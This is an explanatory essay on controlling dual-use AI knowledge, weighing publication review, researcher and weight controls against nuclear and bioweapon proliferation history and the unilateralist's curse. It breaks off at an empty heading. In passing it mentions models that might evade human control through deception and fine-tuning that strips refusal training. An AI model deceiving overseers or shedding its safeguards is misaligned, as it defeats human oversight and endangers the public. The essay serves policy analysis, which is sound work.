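# Supply-side controls on dual-use technical knowledge in AI development

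## What is a supply-side control on technical knowledge?

A supply-side control limits who can obtain a dangerous capability. Export licensing of nuclear equipment is the classic case. When the capability rests on technical knowledge, there is often no shipment for customs officers to inspect, because the knowledge moves in papers, in computer files and in the heads of people who change jobs. In AI development, supply-side controls include reviewing research before publication, restricting what researchers may share and with whom, and limiting access to AI models. Whether these controls can work depends heavily on how many people already have the knowledge.

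Dual-use knowledge is technical knowledge that has both beneficial and seriously harmful uses. Its boundaries are disputed. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023) notes that some security experts call anything with a possible military application "dual-use", while many scientists and entrepreneurs reject concerns about hypothetical uses. The same imagery satellite can serve commercial customers, help verify an arms-control treaty and make weapons more accurate.

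Two kinds of dual-use knowledge matter for AI. One is the knowledge of how to build capable AI: algorithms, training recipes (which data a developer uses, in what order and with what settings) and methods for collecting and cleaning data. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, names computing power, data and algorithms as the main drivers of AI progress, so a control on chips alone leaves data and algorithms free to advance. Almost every individual use of this knowledge is harmless, and the worry is about the finished system. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, gives examples in its definition of a dual-use foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model with dangerous abilities. Such a model might find and exploit software flaws automatically, evade human control through deception, or make it substantially easier for non-experts to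 build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards.

The other body of knowledge concerns how to cause harm directly, for instance by handling dangerous viruses or breaking into computer networks. AI models can contain such knowledge, and users can learn it from them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. A control on building AI and a control on hazardous biology can therefore apply to the same trained model.

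### The forms knowledge takes

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can write down and copy, as in a paper, code or a recipe. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice or from one another, and that written instructions do not fully convey. Export-control rules have long made a similar distinction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Appendix 5* contains definitions from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among supplier states. These definitions separate "technical data" (blueprints, formulae, manuals) from "technical assistance" (instruction, skills, training, working knowledge). Under them, assistance may also involve a transfer of data. For example, an engineer who trains a foreign team usually brings documents.

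*What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that machine learning relies on tacit knowledge, even though its products are all files. The paper uses three categories from the sociologist Harry Collins. Relational tacit knowledge consists of details that authors omit because they expect readers to know them from earlier work. Somatic tacit knowledge is the feel for the work that practitioners develop, such as the ability to judge from a training log that something has gone wrong. Collective tacit knowledge consists of conventions that a research community shares but doesn't spell out, such as standard training tricks. Li and colleagues built a software agent to recover each kind in turn: it compares a paper with the code of the papers it cites, runs and debugs its own attempt, then looks for patterns across many similar projects. On 40 recent papers, the agent's versions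 performed, on average, within about 10 per cent of the official code. The agent could thus recover most of the missing knowledge where related code was public and a trial run took little compute, but neither condition holds for a large training run inside a secretive company.

In biology, tacit knowledge involves manual skill and the use of equipment, and researchers dispute how strong a barrier it is. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices spend eight weeks in a laboratory, without human guidance, attempting tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with access to language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026),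 in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, including the wrong DNA fragments. The novices therefore lacked some correct explicit knowledge, so the trial does not establish that text cannot replace practice. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, add that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills.

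Knowledge can also sit inside an object that people use without understanding it, such as a dataset, a piece of software or a trained model. *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026), an essay from a physicist's perspective, argues that language models make human know-how copyable at scale for the first time, where it once passed only through close contact between people. Collins and a co-author, Thorne, dispute this. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), they hold that scientists decide which papers to take seriously using judgement formed in conversation within small, closed expert groups, and that language models cannot currently access that judgement. Both positions can be right about different tasks, since a model may well pass on the routine skill of a trade but miss what leading specialists tell each other in conversation.

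### Weights, hosted models and open-weight models

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so a single file transfer can give someone else a model that cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A hosted model's weights stay on the provider's servers, and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model's weights are available for anyone to download, run and modify. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and can be hosted or open-weight.

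Whether a provider hosts a model or releases its weights determines how much control it keeps. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that a provider can monitor the use of a hosted model and withdraw access, but doing so means seeing users' prompts and perhaps excluding some users. Once people have downloaded the weights, the provider can no longer monitor use or withdraw access. Websites that distribute an open-weight model can take it down, which stops casual users, but as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out, nobody can recall the copies already made.

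Other people can build on a finished model through fine-tuning or distillation. Fine-tuning means training the model further on additional data, to suit it to a task such as legal drafting. It can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, which is hard to prevent once someone has the weights. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. It does not require the teacher's weights, so a rival who can send enough questions to a hosted model can attempt it. Hosting therefore slows the spread of a capability but does not prevent it.

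### Supply, demand and resilience

Supply-side controls are one of three ways to reduce the danger from a technology. Demand-side measures reduce the motive to acquire it. For example, a state has less reason to want a weapon if it feels secure or would lose valuable trade. Resilience is the ability to prevent, withstand or repair harm after a capability has spread. Bengio and colleagues list screening DNA orders and protocols for responding to cyberattacks as examples of resilience-building. DNA screening is close to a supply-side control because it restricts the supply of a material, but it leaves the knowledge available and makes it harder to use.

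Governments have combined these methods differently. Gallagher and colleagues, at the University of Maryland, sort the history of strategic trade controls into four approaches:

- **Unilateral access denial:** one country tries to keep a technology from everyone else. The United States did this with nuclear weapons knowledge in 1946, excluding even Britain and Canada, which had helped to develop the bomb.
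- **Allies versus adversaries:** a bloc shares technology among its members and withholds it from rivals, as the United States and Western Europe did towards the Soviet bloc.
- **Suppliers against seekers:** all who can supply a technology, including states that are not allies, agree on what to withhold and from whom. The Nuclear Suppliers Group of 1974 brought Western countries and the Soviet Union together on these terms.
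- **Cooperative management:** holders and seekers agree on rules for acceptable use and on inspections, in exchange for access. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the main example.

The first three are supply-side controls because they deny access. Gallagher and colleagues class cooperative management as mainly a demand-side strategy because it aims to reduce the desire for the weapon, although the treaty also obliges nuclear states not to help others acquire one.

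Denial works best at a chokepoint, a necessary input or step controlled by so few actors that restricting it is practical. Advanced chips are a chokepoint, but software seldom provides one. Gallagher and colleagues expect that efforts to deny access to a technology that is almost entirely software will fail. Their expectation fits an algorithm that is already public better than a hosted frontier model, which is also software but can be used only through the provider's servers.

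### Publication, people and tools

Controls on knowledge apply at three points, which correspond roughly to the forms above. Publication controls govern what a laboratory releases in writing. Controls on people govern who may learn a skill, where they may work and whom they may teach. Controls on tools govern access to the models, weights, datasets and software that contain knowledge in usable form. The match is inexact because a departing employee may take files as well as skills.

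*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists controls of all these types and grades the readiness of the technology for each. Restricting access to a limited set of users, limiting the open release of models and tracking key researchers all get the highest grade, while security for weights and algorithmic secrets gets a middling one. The grades cover only technical obstacles. Tracking researchers, for example, needs no new technology but would meet legal and political resistance. Barnett and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where researchers have drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, and the paper's list reflects what such a halt would need.

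A private company can also impose such a control. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a model that is strong at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) notes that Chinese and Russian firms did not get access, and that the restriction "works like an export control" although no government imposed it.

### Five firms or thousands of people

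If only five firms know how to train a certain kind of model, a government that wants to contain the knowledge has to persuade only five management teams, but there are many more people to watch, because the firms' technical staff hold the knowledge. Scher cites estimates of the number of researchers relevant to frontier AI that range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer, with tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure. The firms can do much of the watching themselves, since they control the buildings, computer accounts and employment contracts.

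Now suppose that the same knowledge has reached thousands of academics, small developers and hobbyists in many countries. Each of them has to be persuaded separately, often with no employer to act as an intermediary for the authorities. Gallagher and colleagues argue that the more widely an advanced technology has spread, the more parties must take part for a control to be effective. The spread of a capability from its first holders to others is called diffusion. It makes central oversight, the supervision of all relevant holders by one authority, harder because the authority has more holders to find.

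Having more holders also makes it more likely that one of them will leak. In Commey's model of how actors obtain a withheld capability, if several independent routes exist and route *j* succeeds at a constant rate λⱼ per year, the combined rate of first success is λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ, and the expected wait is one divided by that sum. The same reasoning applies to leaks. Five holders who each leak at a rate of 0.01 per year give an expected wait of 20 years. Ten thousand holders with the same rate give less than four days, and each would have to leak at 1/2,000 of that rate to match the five. These rates are invented, and real holders influence one another, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

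How much harm one defection does depends on the form of the knowledge. A person who leaves with a tacit skill can teach one new team at a time, while a file can reach everyone. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that the leak of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023 led to many derivative models. Writing about missile technology in *Intangible Threats*, Montiel (2025) observes that knowledge needs to be transferred only once, since the recipient can keep it, use it and pass it on.

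### One training method, from notebook to model

A researcher at a frontier company might find a way of ordering training data that halves the computing power a model needs. At first, the method would be recorded in a laboratory notebook and known to a few colleagues. Only the company could act at this stage, because nobody outside would know there was anything to control. It could restrict access to the files and rely on trade-secret law. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that law protects information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable precautions to keep secret. These precautions may be weak in practice; *AI Integrity* (2026) describes securing algorithmic secrets as a significantly underdeveloped field. Under the kind of international agreement that Scher examines, inspectors could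 also review the research plan before the experiment.

The researcher then drafts a paper. An employer or public authority that reviews it before publication can still block the release of the written method with a single decision. Once the paper is published, the information in it is generally known and trade-secret protection ends. Readers may still lack the settings and habits that made the method work, at least until they experiment themselves.

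Suppose the company blocks the paper and the researcher resigns to join a competitor. A confidentiality agreement can forbid the researcher to take the notebook or disclose specific information, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that such agreements do not stop expertise and general insights from moving with the person. If the method is on a US control list, explaining it to a foreign colleague in California may count as a deemed export, which is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats such a release as an export to that person's country, but enforcement depends on someone noticing the conversation.

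At the new firm, a colleague adds the method to a public code library. Developers can then use it without understanding it, so the need for tacit knowledge limits its spread much less. The firm could have reviewed the code before release, and the hosting site can remove it afterwards, but people who have already downloaded it will still have copies.

Finally, the firm trains a model with the method and releases the model. The weights give their holder the model's abilities, including any hazardous biology it has learned, but don't directly reveal how the firm ordered its data. If the firm hosts the model, it can screen users, watch for misuse and look for signs of distillation, but if it publishes the weights, it can act only before the upload.

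Another laboratory may find the same method independently. Independent rediscovery and a rival's model are both substitutes, meaning other routes to a capability that are good enough for the purpose. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out around half of them with less computing power than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. Scher knows of no method that could reliably detect all clusters of that size. But some of the most consequential innovations show their value only in large, more visible experiments, so a government would be more likely to notice a rival testing one of those.

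## Did controls on weapons know-how work in the past?

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of attempts to control technical knowledge. Physicists began to withhold papers voluntarily in 1940, and the United States made secrecy a legal requirement in 1946. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, strict American secrecy failed to stop the Soviet Union and Britain from building atomic bombs, and other European countries developed nuclear programmes of their own. Governments later relied on export controls, which restrict the sale of equipment and materials as well as information. These controls have rarely stopped a capable state that was determined to get a weapon, but they have delayed some states by years.

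### Gas centrifuges in twenty countries

A gas centrifuge separates the kind of uranium that weapons need from the much larger quantity that they cannot use. The machine is dual-use because most power stations also need uranium enriched this way, though to a lesser degree. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) includes documents in which the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, warned that a secret centrifuge plant would "not be too difficult" to build. According to the Archive, the commission's chairman and the Secretary of State began working with Western European allies in 1960 to put new centrifuge research under secrecy and export controls.

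In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined whether such controls can still keep a country from making weapons material. Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and former State Department adviser, used the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and formerly secret American and British government studies. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the research covered 21 programmes and included conversations with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

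Most of the programmes needed little help. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reports in the commentary *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of the twenty countries built enrichment facilities without outside assistance, and that several others could have done so. Fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Kemp's paper, as quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), and he thought that many or most developing countries could now muster similar resources. The wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed some 12,000 people at its peak. By the 1960s, Kemp writes, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year, and in 2014 such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million.

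Export controls would not have stopped these programmes, because they act on goods and information that cross a border. The information needed for a basic centrifuge had long been public, and a country could build one with simple tools and uncontrolled materials. Kemp adds that the requirements for a weapon have stayed the same for half a century while most countries' industrial skills have grown. He therefore concludes that the technical barrier slowly disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. A small secret plant is also hard to detect from a distance, so other governments may not learn of it in time to respond.

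Kemp concludes that policy has to turn to the reasons states want nuclear weapons. Some want them out of fear, and other governments can work to reduce the threats they face. Others want them for status, which is harder to address, though Kemp hopes for a norm under which a leader who pursues the bomb earns contempt at home and abroad. The strongest support for this view comes from countries such as Italy and Sweden, which developed centrifuges but never built a weapon. Kemp attributes such restraint to norms and to the economic and security ties that a weapons program would have put at risk.

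### Delay and detection

Kemp does not want to abolish export controls, and he grants several of the objections to his argument. Jenkins notes that controls force a state to develop its own machines and to spend time finding and fixing their faults. Controls also make high-performance centrifuges harder to obtain, and they still limit routes to the bomb that do not use centrifuges. In Libya, and possibly in Iraq, the state's own institutions could not sustain a research programme, and a shortage of imported technology makes such weakness worse. This qualifies Kemp's claim that centrifuges are within reach of nearly all states, because a government may have access to the necessary tools and still be unable to organise the people who would use them. His claim also extrapolates from countries that chose to try.

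The cost is also disputed. Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, estimates that a state would need at least a few hundred million dollars to develop the technology for enrichment on a meaningful scale, even with stolen designs. Kemp's $20 million isn't directly comparable because it is the price of one minimal plant. Neither sum would deter a government that badly wanted a weapon, but one as large as Acton's would make it tempting to buy technology abroad, and trade controls can restrict those purchases. Acton counted about 110 states with some ability to make the non-nuclear components that nuclear facilities use, but only fourteen that operated enrichment plants. Kemp's account of states' motives can explain much of that gap, but money and the difficulty of the work probably explain some of it.

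Controls can also expose a programme, because a state's purchases of restricted parts can be traced. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, describes how this happened to A. Q. Khan's network. Khan stole centrifuge plans from the European enrichment company Urenco for Pakistan and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. All the customers used the same parts, so intelligence agencies knew what to look for. By 2000, American and British agencies knew about the shipments to Libya, and in 2003 they could follow a cargo from the factory to the ship on which it was intercepted. The discovery exposed the customers' plans along with Pakistan's and led to tighter export controls.

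This benefit depends on the state choosing to buy from abroad. The thirteen countries in Kemp's study that worked alone had no foreign supplier for an intelligence agency to watch. A control that pushes a government towards making everything at home may therefore slow it down but also remove the best warning of what it is doing.

### The case that tacit knowledge slows proliferation

Kemp's argument implies that a competent state can work out what it needs. Some sociologists and historians have stressed how long that takes. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) even argued that the world could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons, which they call uninvention. Textbook physics would survive a long period of disarmament, but the designers' skill exists only in people. If design stopped and no new generation learned from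 the old one, anyone who wanted a bomb would have to repeat something like the original process of invention. In the version of the paper published in MacKenzie's book *Knowing Machines*, they suggest that a gap of about two generations might be enough for the skill to be lost.

MacKenzie and Spinardi offer three kinds of evidence. The first comes from Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory where the United States designed its first atomic bombs. Physicists had expected the design work to be simple once they had the nuclear material. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised a colleague not to join because the task would be too easy. The laboratory eventually had several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

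MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of American weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that they still needed judgement even with their computer models, some of which ran to a million lines of code. They had acquired that judgement by working beside experienced colleagues and seeing how tests turned out. The United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers.

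The third is the record of countries that tried to repeat the achievement. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of an American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. China needed about nine years. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and then spent several years learning to make it work. Iraq bought much of the specialised equipment that earlier programmes had built for themselves, but lacked skilled staff and had no weapon by 1991, some fifteen years after it started.

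MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge weak points in their argument. Some of the knowledge the physicists lacked may have been written knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy. Weapons designers who wanted to keep testing had a motive to say that computer models were not enough. Nearly all the programmes also had to produce their own nuclear material, so nobody can tell how much of the delay came from design. An Israeli air raid in 1981 also set Iraq back. People in later programmes, unlike those in the first, know that the task is possible and can draw on skills from civilian nuclear power. MacKenzie and Spinardi also could not rule out that someone willing to take short cuts might make a crude weapon fairly quickly.

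In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Dennis describes the second American weapons laboratory, which opened at Livermore, California, in 1952. Its staff had all the written knowledge from Los Alamos and access to the country's stock of nuclear material, so a shortage of either can't explain why their first two tests failed. They had chosen unfamiliar designs and materials, which made the task harder than copying, but the failures still show that good scientists with the full written record could go wrong when none of them had built a weapon before.

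Dennis's conclusion is more modest than uninvention. A programme without tacit knowledge is likely to fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but it will probably not stop. He calls the lack of such knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. The delay is valuable because it gives diplomacy and economic pressure time to work. Dennis proposes that governments try to interrupt the learning as well as the supply of materials. American programmes that found civilian work for former Soviet weapons scientists were one such attempt.

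He also points out that tacit knowledge does not stay tacit. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory relied on the one technician who could get it to work. Manufacturers later built the method into a machine that any laboratory can buy. A skill barrier that existed in 1950 may therefore have been gone by 1990, which fits with when Kemp says the technical barrier to centrifuges disappeared. Kemp studied the production of nuclear material, while MacKenzie and Spinardi mainly studied weapon design, so their findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

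### Why well-funded bioweapons programmes struggled

Biological weapons seem to need less specialised materials and equipment than nuclear ones, since the starting material occurs in nature and much of the equipment is ordinary. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) found that the right information and expertise were not enough for success, which also depended on how a programme organised its work, how its managers behaved and how its parts fitted together. In her later book, *Barriers to bioweapons*, she argues that specialised skill is especially important because living organisms are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably. According to a review by the Arms Control Association, the book draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists.

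*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of the book, shows that the programmes failed in different ways. In the Soviet Union, central planning, shortages, political interference and secrecy led staff to focus on following procedure, and some faked their results. The American programme had low priority, no unified management and repeated reorganisations. Written instructions did not make up for such problems, because laboratory workers constantly adapt their protocols and seldom record the changes. New teams usually learned a method from someone who came to demonstrate it, and secrecy makes such visits difficult. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found the same constraints in South Africa's small programme and in Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that turned to terrorism.

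Weapons programmes that struggled could still be dangerous. A *New Scientist* review, quoted in Pandora Report's *GMU Biodefense Published*, says the main programmes fell well short despite spending billions. Yet the Soviet programme, though wasteful, produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. Poor organisation made it inefficient, but a large enough budget overcame much of the inefficiency. The constraint therefore protects best against actors who cannot afford years of failure.

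The evidence is also becoming dated. In the roundtable's introduction, Eden asks whether the argument will hold for gene-editing tools that became available when the book was nearly finished, and proposes examining which skills each new tool still requires. Hong and colleagues recently attempted this kind of measurement in their laboratory trial.

### Obtaining a technology and putting it to use

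Montgomery, a political scientist, offers a way to fit these findings together by dividing the spread of a technology into four stages. In *diffusion*, a term he uses more narrowly than usual, new users gain access to the technology. In *adoption*, they put it into production or widespread use. In *integration*, they alter existing systems to make room for it, and in *stabilisation*, others try to contain or reverse its effects. Export controls act mainly on diffusion. Poor organisation and the need for tacit knowledge obstruct adoption and integration, while arms control and norms are part of stabilisation.

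Khan's network shows how far getting a design can be from making it work. Urenco had already abandoned the design that Khan stole. The plans were incomplete, contained errors and did not explain the designers' choices. Pakistan nevertheless dropped a simpler machine of its own to pursue the stolen one. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the eventual Pakistani design took six years, against an average of two for countries that developed simpler machines themselves. Libya and Iran bought designs from Khan, along with used and broken parts, and had the same difficulties. Access to an advanced design had led all three countries to attempt something harder than developing a simpler machine themselves.

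From this, Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges was, on balance, a success for non-proliferation because it slowed the programmes and gave their opponents warning. The claim about delay is well supported, but the overall verdict is more doubtful. It depends on the assumption that Pakistan would have done as well as the average country with its own design. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges by the time Jenkins wrote, and North Korea chose a better model from Khan's range and learned to make the parts itself. Montgomery replies that North Korea's first test used plutonium, so the network did not speed up its first bomb, though he accepts that the centrifuges have since enlarged its stockpile.

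The four stages also explain how Kemp can be right about export controls while his critics are right about delay. Thirteen countries did not need anyone to give them access, so a control on access had little effect on them. The slowest countries had obtained the technology but could not absorb it. The states that a supply-side control hinders most are therefore often those least able to use what it withholds.

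### How far the comparison with AI holds

Montgomery discusses how AI could help both nuclear programmes and the inspectors who look for them. He expects the net effect to be small, partly because digital files spread easily but their users still face the old problems of adoption. His forecast concerns nuclear weapons, which a government needs factories and years of practice to build even after it receives a design. The gap between access and adoption is much smaller when the dangerous capability is itself software, because a developer with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model at once.

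Nuclear trade has parallels to both hosting a model and releasing its weights. A supplier that sells reactor fuel keeps the enrichment plant, much as the provider of a hosted model keeps the weights. Urenco supplies centrifuges to plants in the United States and France under what Acton calls a "black box" arrangement, which keeps the operators from learning secret design details. An open-weight model likewise hides its developer's methods, but its recipient can copy it for almost nothing, while a centrifuge operator has only the machines that Urenco delivered.

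The evidence on tacit knowledge applies better to training frontier models. Weapons designers formed their judgement through tests that only a few governments could carry out, much as developers of the largest models form theirs through training runs that few companies can afford. A rival with the published papers might therefore still lose time, as the Soviet Union did with Fuchs's documents. The delay could shrink faster than in the nuclear case, because public code can replace some skills and AI models may supply others.

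A larger difference is that a nuclear weapon requires material as well as knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that control over weapons-grade uranium and plutonium has been the most prominent barrier to nuclear proliferation, so some of the apparent success of controls on knowledge is due to controls on material. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American experiment that tried to isolate the role of knowledge. The Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists, chosen because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, to produce a credible design from unclassified sources. They produced one on paper, but building the bomb would also have required nuclear material and an organisation.

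Uranium is also countable. Acton explains that the amount of weapons-usable uranium entering an enrichment plant must equal the amount leaving it in the product and the waste. IAEA inspectors can therefore compare a state's declarations with their own measurements, although they can never be certain because of measurement errors and sampling. No such check exists for model weights, because a thief who copies them leaves the original in place. Advanced chips are the closest AI equivalent to scarce nuclear material, and inspectors could in principle count them. But running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so chip controls are better at limiting who can build a frontier model than who can use one that has already spread.

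Finally, nearly all of these cases concern states. Kemp's alternative to technology controls relies on things governments value, such as trade, alliances and international standing. Terrorist groups and lone criminals have little of this to lose, so if supply-side controls fail against them, trying to change their motives is a weaker substitute than it is with states. The organisational barriers may still hold such groups back in projects that need a team, a laboratory and years of work, as they did with Aum Shinrikyo, but they protect much less against a cyberattack that one person can launch with a capable model.

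Governments also had more time to respond to nuclear proliferation than they would have after a release of model weights. They tightened nuclear export rules after discovering Iraq's secret programme and again after exposing Khan's network. They could still act because the programmes moved slowly and depended on shipments. Closing Khan's network cut off its customers' supply of parts, but people who have downloaded model weights need no further deliveries.

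## Can publication be restricted when many people could publish?

Pre-publication review can keep a method secret only if everyone who could publish it is required to submit to review, and often they aren't. When several laboratories have the same result, each can release it regardless of what the others decide, so it stays secret only until the laboratory most eager to publish does so.

### The unilateralist's curse

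Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this causes trouble even when every holder acts in good faith. Suppose that N people hold a result and each independently has a probability p of publishing it. One holder stays silent with probability 1 − p, and all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one publishes is therefore:

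P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each holder independently has a 1 per cent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one will publish is about 5 per cent with five holders, 63 per cent with 100 and more than 99.9 per cent with 1,000.

In the model, p comes from honest mistakes. Each holder's estimate of the social value of publication equals the true value plus a random error. If publication would do harm, p is the chance that a holder's error is large enough to make publication look beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues give the errors a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. When the true value is −1, a single holder publishes wrongly about 16 per cent of the time. With four holders, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50 per cent. Nobody in the model is selfish, and the holders underestimate as often as they overestimate. But one holder is enough to publish, so the outcome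 depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high, which is also why auction winners often overpay.

A count of those who could publish a result has to include people who could work it out for themselves. Until the late 1970s, according to Bostrom and colleagues, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided not to reveal it. Although none of the four had changed that decision, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that secrecy kept nuclear policy away from public scrutiny.

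### Norms and shared judgement

The formula assumes that holders decide independently, but they read the same papers and often share an employer, so their judgements tend to be correlated. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a persuasive argument for openness circulates in a field. If it does, each holder publishes with a probability of 10 per cent; otherwise nobody publishes. Each holder's overall chance of publishing is still 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one of 100 holders publishes is about 10 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if decisions were independent. It stays at about 10 per cent for 1,000 holders. Secrecy then depends on whether the argument circulates, and if it does, about 100 of the 1,000 holders will publish.

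Bostrom and colleagues propose a norm, the "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone make themselves less likely to act on their own judgement. One method is for each holder of the knowledge to estimate the value of publishing as if everyone else had judged it harmful, since only then does the holder's own choice make a difference. In one version of the model, the estimated benefit a holder should require before publishing rises from 0.54 with two holders to 1 with four. To use this method, holders need some idea of how many of them there are.

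Voting is simpler. With five holders and a true value of −1, independent action leads to publication about 58 per cent of the time, while a majority vote does so about 3 per cent of the time. Majority voting also does better than requiring unanimity. If publication would be beneficial, with a true value of +1, five holders who each had a veto would allow it only about 42 per cent of the time, because the holder with the most pessimistic estimate would decide. A review system in which any of several bodies can block a paper will therefore suppress too much useful research.

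A norm against publishing also works only if nearly everyone follows it. If 950 of 1,000 holders never publish and the other 50 each still have a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one publishes is about 40 per cent. Scientists have sometimes reached broad agreement. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety guidelines. In the early 2000s a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information especially open to misuse. Journals were a reasonable place to control publication because there were far fewer of them than authors, but they offer less control in machine learning, where researchers can post papers and code online without an editor's approval. Governments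 can't easily restrict publication themselves, because free-speech protections limit bans on publication and export rules often exempt published material.

Some critics doubt that the unilateralist's curse needs correcting. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret American documents about the Vietnam War, although colleagues with access to them would probably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue that unilateral action has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past scholars may have been so deferential that more independence helped. The objection is strong against a general rule of conformity in science but weaker against a narrow rule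 for hazardous methods, because people can reject a bad theory after it is published but cannot withdraw a working method.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the problem. Researchers may find this harder than the model suggests, because they earn credit for publishing first. The model omits this reward, which would increase p.

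### When publication helps attackers or defenders

The curse matters only if publication would do more harm than good. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to judge this. It covers only deliberate misuse and protection against it, so a paper that fails its test might still be worth publishing for its scientific or economic benefits.

Shevlane and Dafoe first consider whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. If so, publication adds little to the danger. Attackers must also be able to understand and apply what they read. Publication therefore most helps those who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it, a range the two call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what the researcher releases. A scientific insight helps strong teams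 that had narrowly missed it, code helps people who could not have written it from the paper, and model weights help those who cannot afford to train a model.

The same tests apply to defenders, who may already know about a threat or be unable to act on a warning. Defenders also need a fix that works and a practical way to deploy it. Some fixes can be made in one place, such as a change to a website's code, but others require millions of people to replace equipment or change their habits.

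Researchers often argue that withholding is pointless because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to set this argument aside and ask what decision they would like the whole field to adopt, since otherwise each group can justify publishing by pointing to the next. Their advice is sound where a field can act together, but a single company whose rivals will publish next month gains little by following it alone and loses the credit for publishing first.

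### Why the answer for software may not carry over

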